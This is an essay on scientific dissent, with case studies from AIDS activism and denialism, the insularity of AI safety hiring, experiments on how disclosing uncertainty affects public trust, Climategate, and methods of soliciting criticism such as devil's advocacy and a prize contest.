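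In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated how many lives South Africa lost by not treating more people with HIV. They compared the number treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could feasibly have treated, assuming a slow start that reached about half of those in need by 2005. The real figure that year was 23%, and neighbouring Botswana and Namibia were doing much better. The researchers put the loss at more than 330,000 lives, or about 2.2 million years of life. They also estimated that nevirapine could have protected 35,000 babies from infection. The economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar total, about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007, by comparing the rest of the country with the Western Cape, where the provincial government provided the drugs sooner.

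Both figures measure the harm done by the government's delay, and denial was not the only reason for the delay. The drugs were very expensive in 2000, and many clinics could not have provided them. Chigwedere and colleagues tried to allow for this by assuming a slow start, and cost cannot explain the restrictions on nevirapine, which its manufacturer had offered free. Duesberg's share of the blame is harder to estimate, because Mbeki had other reasons to distrust Western drug companies.

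### Telling them apart at the time

In 1994 a listener could have confused TAG with the deniers. Both were unpopular minorities who doubted the value of AIDS drugs and accused most activists of uncritically accepting the drug companies' claims. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to distinguish useful critics from harmful ones.

Helen Longino set out four requirements that a community must meet for criticism to improve its knowledge. It needs recognised places for criticism, members who respond to it, public standards that both sides accept, and a rough equality of intellectual authority, so that a claim doesn't win just because powerful people hold it. The committee that approved saquinavir's dose met only some of these. Harrington had a seat and could object, but the people who answered him did not show him the data. Duesberg got a better hearing, because a leading journal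 published his claims and later studies tested them. Longino also expects critics to respond to evidence, and Duesberg did this less well than TAG, which dropped its opposition once Roche had met the conditions.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, writing about climate scepticism in 2015, proposed criteria for dissent that damages science. They count it as harmful if it meets all four of these conditions:

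- Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences.
- The dissenters' research violates established standards.
- The dissenters are much less willing to accept risks to producers, such as an unnecessary restriction on a safe product, than risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

These criteria work well for a study funded by an oil company, but they don't cover Duesberg's dissent, which may have contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths. He was not protecting any producer, and he said he was protecting patients from a poisonous drug, which is a concern about public risk. Biddle and Leuschner offered their criteria only as sufficient for calling dissent harmful, so dissent that doesn't meet them may still be harmful.

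Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such criteria can be reliable. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) they argue that people who disagree about the science will often disagree about the standards and the risks too, and that attempts to pick out bad dissenters are likely to silence good ones. The saquinavir dispute supports their argument. In August 1994 most AIDS activists would have said that delay would kill people and that TAG had broken with everything the movement had learned about trials, so they would probably have classed TAG's dissent as harmful before any other.

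A more modest test is to ask critics what evidence would change their minds, and then see whether it does. TAG had published its answer fourteen months before the approval hearing, and it kept its word although it still thought saquinavir was a poor drug. TAG deserves credit for describing particular trials and saying what it would accept from Roche. A call for more research is not enough by itself, because tobacco companies made such calls for decades.

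This test takes time. In 1987 it would have given little reason to fault Duesberg, who was asking a reasonable question that nobody could yet answer, and the researchers who tried to answer it learned something about HIV. By 1995, five years before Mbeki put him on the panel, evidence from the laboratory and from haemophilia patients had answered his question, and he was rejecting the answers.

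## Who joins, who stays away and who leaves

Mark Harrington could object to the dose of saquinavir because he had a seat on the committee planning the trial. Many people who doubt a field's approach have no such seat, because they never joined the field or have already left. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process in organisations as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and people who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time the staff become more alike, which Schneider thought could make an organisation slow to adapt when its circumstances change.

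Suppose 2,000 people are interested in a field and half of them doubt its main strategy. Suppose also that, at each stage, those who share the field's view are one and a half times as likely to continue as the doubters.

| Stage | Share the field's view | Doubt it | Proportion who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Apply | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Get a job | 45 | 20 | 69% |
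| Still there after five years | 27 | 8 | 77% |

Nobody in this example has lied, kept quiet or changed their mind. An anonymous survey of the remaining 35 people would find sincere agreement, not the pretence that Kuran described. But that agreement would be weak evidence that the strategy is good, because people who agreed with it were more likely to stay.

Some selection of this kind is harmless. Astronomy departments don't hire astrologers, and that doesn't make agreement among astronomers less trustworthy. The cycle does damage when it filters people by their answers to questions that are still open. In 1998 Schneider and his colleagues compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation had more similar personalities than chance would explain. They did not ask about opinions on strategy, so their study doesn't show that organisations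 filter people by those opinions.

### How people find AI safety

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety gains and keeps members. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, where Ahmed presented the work, they examined four of the community's activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company, and keep up with safety research on the forums. By then, most of what she knows about the dangers of AI would have come from people worried about them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the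 field, reads the study as a warning about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

An ethnography like this can show how people enter a field, but not how many take each route. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25% put a university group among their top four influences, 20% named the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Six in ten named something that her team at Coefficient was funding. But Coefficient chose the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants, and they would not have included anyone whom a university group had put off the subject.

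Asya also collected the stories of people whose work she thinks is important, and some of them came to the field partly through disagreement. Catherine became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group. Aric left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety mattered but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to pursue it. Doubters evidently can join, but we can't tell from a few success stories how often they do.

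### Getting hired

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme for alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said they learned more about a candidate from working with that person, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They wanted this assurance because the field has few senior people to supervise juniors, and a bad hire wastes those supervisors' time. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for his research group, similarly says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that an applicant he doesn't know is "literally a random person from the internet".

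None of these people set out to exclude critics. Still, well-placed colleagues are more likely to give you a warm reference if you haven't annoyed them. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost mentors and collaborators because of their critique.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who ran organisations or recruited for them. Five of those seven described questions about applicants' values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as its events and vocabulary. One applicant held back feedback on the hiring process because the organisation might also act as a reference. Someone who is afraid to criticise hiring will probably also be reluctant to criticise the field's strategy. Most of the applicants came forward in response to an earlier article about hiring problems, so they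 may have had worse experiences than average.

Insularity has not stopped recruitment. AI safety organisations employed roughly 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. This growth does not contradict Schneider's cycle, which predicts that recruits will be alike, not scarce. An employer with hundreds of applicants can more easily insist on agreement as well as competence than one with only five.

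### Seventeen insiders

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their community had made. Eight said it was too insular, four said some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and four said there was too little independent thought. Ole Jorgensen told McLean that many people were probably deferring to others without noticing.

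Some critics of insularity wanted more contact with academic computer science, and others with social scientists or researchers in AI ethics. Two complained that terms like "p(doom)" (the probability of an AI catastrophe) put newcomers off. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because some members wanted to work only with people who thought as they did. People also disagreed about extreme views. David Krueger, an AI professor, thought the field was too timid about saying that AI might take over.

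These interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, before much of the field's recent growth. McLean chose people for their seniority and range of opinion, and partly for how easily he could reach them. Several respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from there was available to interview. He did not raise every subject with everyone, so the count of eight is a minimum. More importantly, all 17 respondents took the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at least somewhat seriously and had joined the field, so the sample excluded people whom insularity had kept out.

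The interviews also suggest that people in AI safety don't all think alike. McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and he thought the field was more divided than an outsider would guess. Many of the critics he interviewed let him print their names.

### People who stay outside

Academics kept their distance from AI safety for years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Some safety researchers were content with this distance. When Krueger asked those outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

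*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared the opinions of people inside and outside the field. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
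| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Schneider's cycle would produce gaps like these, but good evidence of danger would too, if the people who studied it most closely became the most worried. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field had also attended.

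Field suggests that sceptics may not know the literature. Only 21% of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents short passages to read, some of them warnings about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that they only lacked information, because the reading took just a few minutes.

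Whatever kept these experts out, it was often not indifference. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, have mostly worked apart from AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same camp. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random.

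Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the safety and ethics camps depends on a small elite is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but they still lay on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. The concentration therefore arises mostly because a few people have very many coauthors. The boundary between the camps is also blurry. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists.

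Co-authorship is also weak evidence of why people stay apart. Researchers tend to write with others who work on the same problem, however well they get on with people in neighbouring fields. But ethics and safety researchers each have their own reasons for avoiding the other camp. Some ethics researchers believe that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while two of McLean's interviewees thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss such concerns.

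### The split in San Francisco

Activists who can't agree on priorities may form separate groups. ACT UP San Francisco grew to several hundred members after the city hosted the International AIDS Conference in 1990, and that September it split. POZ reports that some members wanted to make fighting racism, sexism, classism and homophobia the top priority because they saw them as root causes of the epidemic. Others thought saving lives through better treatment had to come first, and they left to form ACT UP/Golden Gate.

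At first the two groups worked well together, and each could pursue what it cared about most. But the original group, ACT UP San Francisco, lost members to death and burnout, and many of the people who knew most about treatment were now in the other group, Golden Gate. Around the start of 1994, David Pasquarelli and Michael Bellefountaine arrived from Florida. They later led ACT UP San Francisco into AIDS denial and, according to Katie Krauss, a former member, "polished it off". Krauss recalls that they first tried to attend a Golden Gate meeting, found it closed for Christmas, and ended up in ACT UP San Francisco.

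A group of dissenters can select for agreement as thoroughly as the movement it broke with. By 2000 a weekly meeting of this group drew 16 people, and new members had joined for various reasons. One came for a paid job selling medical marijuana in the group's dispensary, and was then impressed by how healthy the members looked without HIV drugs. Another said her real cause was animal rights.

The deniers believed they were keeping street protest alive, and treated Golden Gate's decision to give up the ACT UP name as a victory. The treatment activists had gained the freedom to concentrate on drugs, but lost control of what people thought ACT UP stood for. The denial emerged four or five years after the split, so the split is hard to blame for it. If the group had stayed together, it might have argued the newcomers out of their beliefs, or it might have fallen apart sooner.

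### Leaving ACT UP New York

About a dozen members of ACT UP New York's Treatment and Data committee left in January 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). The group's *TAG at Ten* attributes their departure to infighting that was interfering with work on research and treatment. That July they published a critique of federal AIDS research, which had no central office to plan and budget it. Congress put their recommendations into a bill that President Clinton signed in June 1993.

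The people who left wrote this anniversary history, and they credit TAG with a good deal, but their account also suggests what they gave up. When TAG protested against the price of a drug that January, eight people chained themselves to trucks, and by the history's own account such protests were becoming less effective than in ACT UP's early days.

Some of those who stayed thought the treatment activists had grown too close to the people they were supposed to be fighting. In 1991 members who felt that federal researchers were neglecting women had proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials. A month after the split, ACT UP debated whether Peter Staley, one of TAG's founders, was colluding with drug companies by asking them to pay for community-based trials. Sarah Schulman, a writer who belonged to ACT UP, argues in *Let the Record Show* (2021) that the group won because some members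 negotiated while others protested; if she is right, the split deprived each side of help it needed from the other.

They lost it gradually. In early 1993 members of both groups disrupted a Hoffmann-La Roche meeting together and chained themselves to the gates of its New Jersey plant.

Leaving ACT UP probably also allowed a minority opinion to survive. TAG's letter about saquinavir would have had little chance in a vote at an ACT UP meeting. But TAG admitted members by invitation, and it sent the letter without hearing from the activists most likely to object. Separate groups of like-minded people can preserve a variety of opinions in a movement, as Zollman's loosely connected doctors did, while each group becomes worse at finding its own mistakes. Members who left ACT UP in despair didn't found new groups, so their reasons are harder to recover.

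### The missing comparison

No study isolates the effect of suppressed dissent on recruitment to a research community. Most of the evidence comes from people who joined, tried to join, or left publicly enough for someone to record it.

An introductory course could anonymously ask all its students what they think of the field's main strategy. Researchers could then track who applies for jobs, who gets one, and who is still there five years later. That would show whether members already agreed with the strategy when they joined or came to agree later. Measuring the effect of how the field treats dissent would also require an experiment. The organisers could send a random half of the students a job invitation that features the field's internal critics and asks for more of them, and send the other half an ordinary one.

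If 20% of doubters normally apply and the new invitation raised that to 25%, the study would need about 1,460 doubters in each half, according to the formula used to size the saquinavir trials. That is a lot, but popular programmes already receive thousands of applications. The invitation would only change what applicants expected, so the researchers would also have to track how many of the critics who got jobs stayed.

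## How public disagreement affects outside trust

Researchers who ask a colleague to keep her criticism private often say they are thinking of outsiders. Voters, patients and ministers might stop trusting a field if they saw its members arguing. Many experimenters have tested this, usually with the climate or vaccines as the subject, and have got mixed results. One reason is that they have tested three different kinds of candour:

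- A scientist states her uncertainty, for example by saying that the sea will rise by 30 to 60 cm.
- Experts disagree in public, with one forecasting 30 cm and another two metres.
- A scientist admits that an earlier forecast of hers was wrong.

Experimenters have measured different kinds of damage from public disagreement. A reader may trust a number less but trust the person who gave it as much as before, or trust both and still refuse a vaccine.

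### Giving a range

At Cambridge, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website, described in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one of them, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was as follows:

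| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Psychologists often report such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03, and the second drop could easily be due to chance. The sentence lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. A randomly chosen person who had seen a range would trust the number less than one who had not about 54% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected if the range had no effect. For the sentence, the figure is about 65%.

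Van der Bles and her colleagues suggest that people are less likely to take a range as a sign of incompetence because it sounds precise. Readers can also reasonably trust the number somewhat less, since they have just learned that it might be wrong.

On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate did not measurably change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But these readers had chosen to take part, and they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7.

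Larger studies have found much the same. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people Covid-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven of the studies were free of major flaws, but those seven also showed no overall effect. Most of the 28 used fictitious communicators, so participants had no existing loyalties or grudges toward them.

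An average effect of zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people responded to uncertainty in the same way whether they liked or disliked immigration. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) concluded that the effect depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. They had predicted that people would trust uncertain evidence less when it supported their own side. If that prediction is right, a field that admits its doubts may lose more trust among its supporters than among its critics.

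In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's website stopped saying flatly that vaccines do not cause autism, although large studies had found no link. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of this change. The study found that even small changes of wording can have serious consequences for trust and for whether people get vaccinated. Stating doubts that the evidence doesn't support is different from admitting real ones, but most readers can't tell the two apart.

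### Experts who contradict one another

Reporting that experts disagree does more harm than reporting a margin of error. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 48 experiments by the kind of uncertainty they described: gaps in knowledge, imprecise measurement, the provisional nature of all science, and disagreement among experts. Disagreement accounted for most of the harmful effects.

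In an experiment about aluminium and Alzheimer's disease, some people read that half the experts saw a link and half denied it, while others read that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain. Both versions left it unclear whether aluminium was dangerous, but *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that people tended to find the source less credible when the experts were in conflict. This gives scientists a reason to present a united position, as contributors to climate assessments have felt they must. It also means that a committee can protect its reputation by replacing an account of its disagreement with a joint statement that the matter is uncertain, which tells the public less.

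Disagreement can also weaken support for action. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment that varied scientists' apparent certainty and found that even modest dissent reduced support. This is bad for anyone who wants the policy, but the public isn't necessarily making a mistake. A voter who learns that 60% of specialists think a chemical is harmful, when she had assumed it was 98%, has good reason to be less keen on banning it. She is mistaken only if the dissent appears greater than it is, a false impression that fossil fuel companies paid to create.

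On average, public disagreement does little damage to outside trust. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that disagreement had an effect of −0.12 on people's attitudes to the subject and −0.08 on credibility, though the effect on credibility could be chance. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09. In an earlier experiment with 2,247 Americans, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that uncertainty usually made no significant difference, though disagreement had a small negative effect when the subject was climate change, but not when it was genetically modified food.

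These experiments probably understate how much a long public dispute can affect trust. Participants typically read one short text, while people outside a real field may hear about a dispute repeatedly for years. But researchers in a real field can answer their critics, and the public sometimes learns who was right.

### Scientists who admit mistakes

In a survey of researchers about losing confidence in their own findings, about a quarter worried about how a public admission would look, according to Social Science Space (2021).

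Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested that fear on 702 German speakers. In their second study, 288 people read an interview with a fictitious psychologist, Dr Kugler. He either called his old findings definite, expressed doubts about them, or did neither. Readers then rated him on six-point scales:

| What Dr Kugler said | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of his future work |
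|---|---|---|---|
| His findings were definite | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing either way | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had doubts | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

Admitting doubts did about as well as saying nothing, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. Insisting that he was right hurt him on every measure. In the other half of the study, a psychologist who promised to adopt reforms, such as sharing his data, was trusted more than one who was undecided, and one who refused was trusted less.

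The effect on trust seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted having overstated a result. Readers thought him more honest but less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the blogger looked careless, whereas a scientist who doubts old work because he now knows better methods looks as if he has learned something. Their own participants came from mailing lists and social networks, and nine in ten in the second study were students or graduates, who may be unusually forgiving of academics.

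Admitting a mistake may help a researcher but still hurt her field. In 2020, Tobias Wingen and colleagues found that people trusted psychology less after learning how often its experiments fail to replicate, and that explaining the reasons did not restore their trust. This finding gives some support to members who want mistakes kept quiet to protect the field.

### Bad news about vaccines

Health officials want people to trust them and to get vaccinated, but candour can help with one while hurting the other. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions were open about its strengths or drawbacks, while others offered only vague reassurance, such as calling its side effects "acceptable". People who read about drawbacks were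 less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Officials who kept quiet about a drawback therefore gained little in this experiment. But candour may still lead to deaths if it means fewer people take a good vaccine this winter, whatever happens to trust in later years.

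The case for candour is stronger when the news might change. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the single figure, leaving a gap of 0.34 between the groups. This happened even though 40% was also outside the range the official had given when he acknowledged the uncertainty.

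In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran a similar two-stage experiment on 2,165 British residents that December, but the bad news fell just inside the range. After learning that the vaccine was less effective than expected, people who had seen the range were more willing to take it than people who had not. When the bad news concerned safety, the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the first stage, people rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale if the researchers also explained why nobody could be sure about side effects.

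In both experiments, everyone saw the bad news within minutes. Outside a laboratory, a forecaster may reasonably hope that bad news never comes, or that people will have forgotten her forecast if it does.

### The emails from East Anglia

In November 2009, a few weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one from 1999, the climatologist Phil Jones told colleagues he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". Opponents took this to mean the planet was cooling and scientists were covering it up.

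The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. Trees in cold northern forests usually grow denser wood in warm summers, so scientists can use old wood to estimate past temperatures. After about 1960, the estimates from many of these trees fell while thermometer readings rose. In a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones ended one tree-ring series at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings, without telling the reader.

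Specialists already knew about the problem, because Jones's colleague Keith Briffa had published it in *Nature* in 1998. But it mattered to anyone looking at the graph, because if tree rings had failed to record recent warming, they might also have failed to record warm periods in the Middle Ages, and the graph would make the present look more unusual than it was. In another of the emails, Briffa had written that he felt "pressure to present a nice tidy story" about the past thousand years when the situation was less simple. This would have seemed like ordinary scientific caution if he had said it publicly in 1999, but it looked like a confession when the email leaked ten years later.

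Three British inquiries reported in 2010, led by a parliamentary committee, the geologist Lord Oxburgh, and the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell. None found that the scientists had fabricated data. Russell's team said the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. It also downloaded the raw temperature records and reproduced the warming trend within days, without the unit's help.

But Russell's team called the 1999 graph misleading. It accepted that there could be good reasons to cut off a series or join two kinds of data, but objected that Jones had not said he had done so. It also found a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" at the unit and the university. Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report, and Britain's information regulator found that the university had mishandled requests for data.

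Opponents called the inquiries a whitewash, and the university had commissioned two of them itself. The temperature record is easier to defend than the inquiries' independence, because others could check it. In 2011 a group led by Richard Muller, a physicist who had been sceptical of the record, built its own record and found almost the same warming.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach et al., 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. The proportion who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists also fell. Fewer than a third of people had followed the story of the leaked emails, but about half of those said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists. The loss of trust was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, some of whom probably already had little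 trust in scientists. Even after the leak, Americans trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

It is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the emails, since the economy was in recession and the weather had been cool. A few months after the leak, according to The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?*, critics also found an unsupported claim about Himalayan glaciers in an IPCC report. The retraction was more embarrassing because the panel's chairman had earlier dismissed an Indian government paper on the glaciers as "voodoo science".

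Jon Krosnick, a Stanford public opinion researcher, told colleagues at the time that they were overreacting. In remarks reprinted by Big Think, he said a sharp fall in regard for climate scientists was "very unlikely", and pointed to the cooler weather. He was relying partly on thirty years' experience, since his latest survey was from 2009. Later evidence supports him on how long the damage lasted. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found that web searches for sceptical terms rose sharply after both embarrassments, but saw no effect lasting more than a few months. By September 2012, 70% of Americans again thought global warming was happening.

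### When silence pays

A field that discloses a doubt pays a small price at once. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless someone exposes the doubt later, and then it pays more. Let *c* be the trust it loses by disclosing, *L* the trust it loses if it is exposed, and *p* the probability of exposure. On average, silence costs less trust only if

p × L < c, or p < c / L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosing an internal disagreement lowers outside trust by one point on a 100-point scale, while having a concealed one exposed lowers it by eight. Silence then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 1/8, or 12.5%.

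The chance that a private doubt is revealed grows with the number of people who know about it. If each of *n* people independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in a year | Average cost of silence | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.4 points | 1 point |
| 14 | 13% | 1.1 points | 1 point |
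| 100 | 63% | 5.1 points | 1 point |

As far as trust is concerned, it can be rational for five people to keep a doubt to themselves for a year, but not for a hundred people to do so. Most of the doubts that people in a research field would like to keep quiet are known to far more than five.

The experiments give rough estimates of *c* and *L*. Giving a range lowered ratings of the source by about 0.03, and bad news lowered them by 0.34 more after a confident claim than after a cautious one. Silence about a margin of error would therefore benefit the source only if the chance of contradiction were below about 9%. Open disagreement lowered ratings by about 0.12, which raises the limit to 35% for silence about a disagreement. These figures come from different studies and don't all measure trust, so the limits could be quite inaccurate. The 35% limit is probably too high, because the official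 in the experiment was only overconfident, and people are likely to be angrier with someone who hid a disagreement on purpose.

The person who decides may weigh the harms differently from the field as a whole. The head of an institute bears most of the harm from an awkward announcement, while the harm from exposure may fall on her successor and on colleagues elsewhere. If she expects to bear only half of *L*, staying silent is better for her until the chance of exposure reaches 25%, although it becomes worse for her field above 12.5%. She may also, sometimes rightly, care more about an approaching vote or funding decision than about trust in five years' time.

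The sum also leaves out what people do with the information. Patients may suffer if they take a drug because researchers kept quiet about its weakness, even if nobody exposes the researchers, or if they refuse a good drug because researchers disclosed a minor drawback. These effects will often matter more than trust, and they can favour either candour or silence.

In hindsight, it is easy to weigh Jones's options. He could have disclosed the problem, which his colleague had already published, in one line of a caption. But the leak is a poor guide to how likely exposure usually is, because nobody can count the misleading graphs whose authors' emails never leaked.

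## Ways of asking for criticism

A doubt that a hundred people share is hard to keep quiet for long, so the leaders of a field have some reason to go looking for it first. They usually do so in one of five ways:

| Method | Who chooses the critic | Who judges the criticism | What must happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned opposition | The group's leader | The group | Nothing |
| Prize contest | Critics volunteer | A panel picked by the organiser | The organiser pays the winners |
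| Adversarial collaboration | The organiser recruits both sides | Both sides, by a test they agree on in advance | They publish the result |
| Outside team | The critics themselves, or an official | Other scientists | Usually nothing |
| Open review | Reviewers volunteer | The authors, with editors watching | The authors answer every comment |

### Assigned opposition

A devil's advocate is asked to argue against whatever the group favours. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as sincere disagreement. In one experiment, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They each read arguments that the researchers had written but presented as coming from other participants. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the reader that the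 award should be low. In some sessions a third argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases, but people who thought he was playing a part mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They tested devil's advocates whose real opinion nobody knew, others who openly disagreed with the position they argued, and others who openly agreed with it. An authentic dissenter helped more than any of them, even the advocates who believed what they were saying, when the others knew the role had been assigned.

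Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending. Loury's account of suspicion suggests that an assigned critic is safe because others can't judge her loyalty from criticism she was told to make. For the same reason, they can't learn from it how many people share the doubt.

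Role-playing may still be better than nothing. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods assign people to dissent, so the study doesn't contradict Nemeth's.

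### The effective altruists' contest

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, held a contest for criticism of effective altruism. According to *Announcing a contest*, the organisers set aside $100,000 and also accepted nominations of other people's work. They received 341 entries and paid $120,000 to 31 winners.

Some winners had criticised the organisers. An anonymous writer received $5,000 for a long list of the Centre's failings, such as understaffing and too few evaluations of its own projects. The physicist Michael Nielsen received $5,000 for an essay that described "EA judo", in which effective altruists tell a critic that she has only helped them do more good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz won $1,000 for *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He praised the organisers for paying for public criticism, but listed 21 assumptions he thought they had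 left unexamined.

The judges came largely from the effective altruism movement, and Nielsen suggested adding a second panel of people strongly opposed to it. One judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but said that most critics repeated old ones, some from 2011. He could not tell whether effective altruists had ignored those points or the critics had not read the replies.

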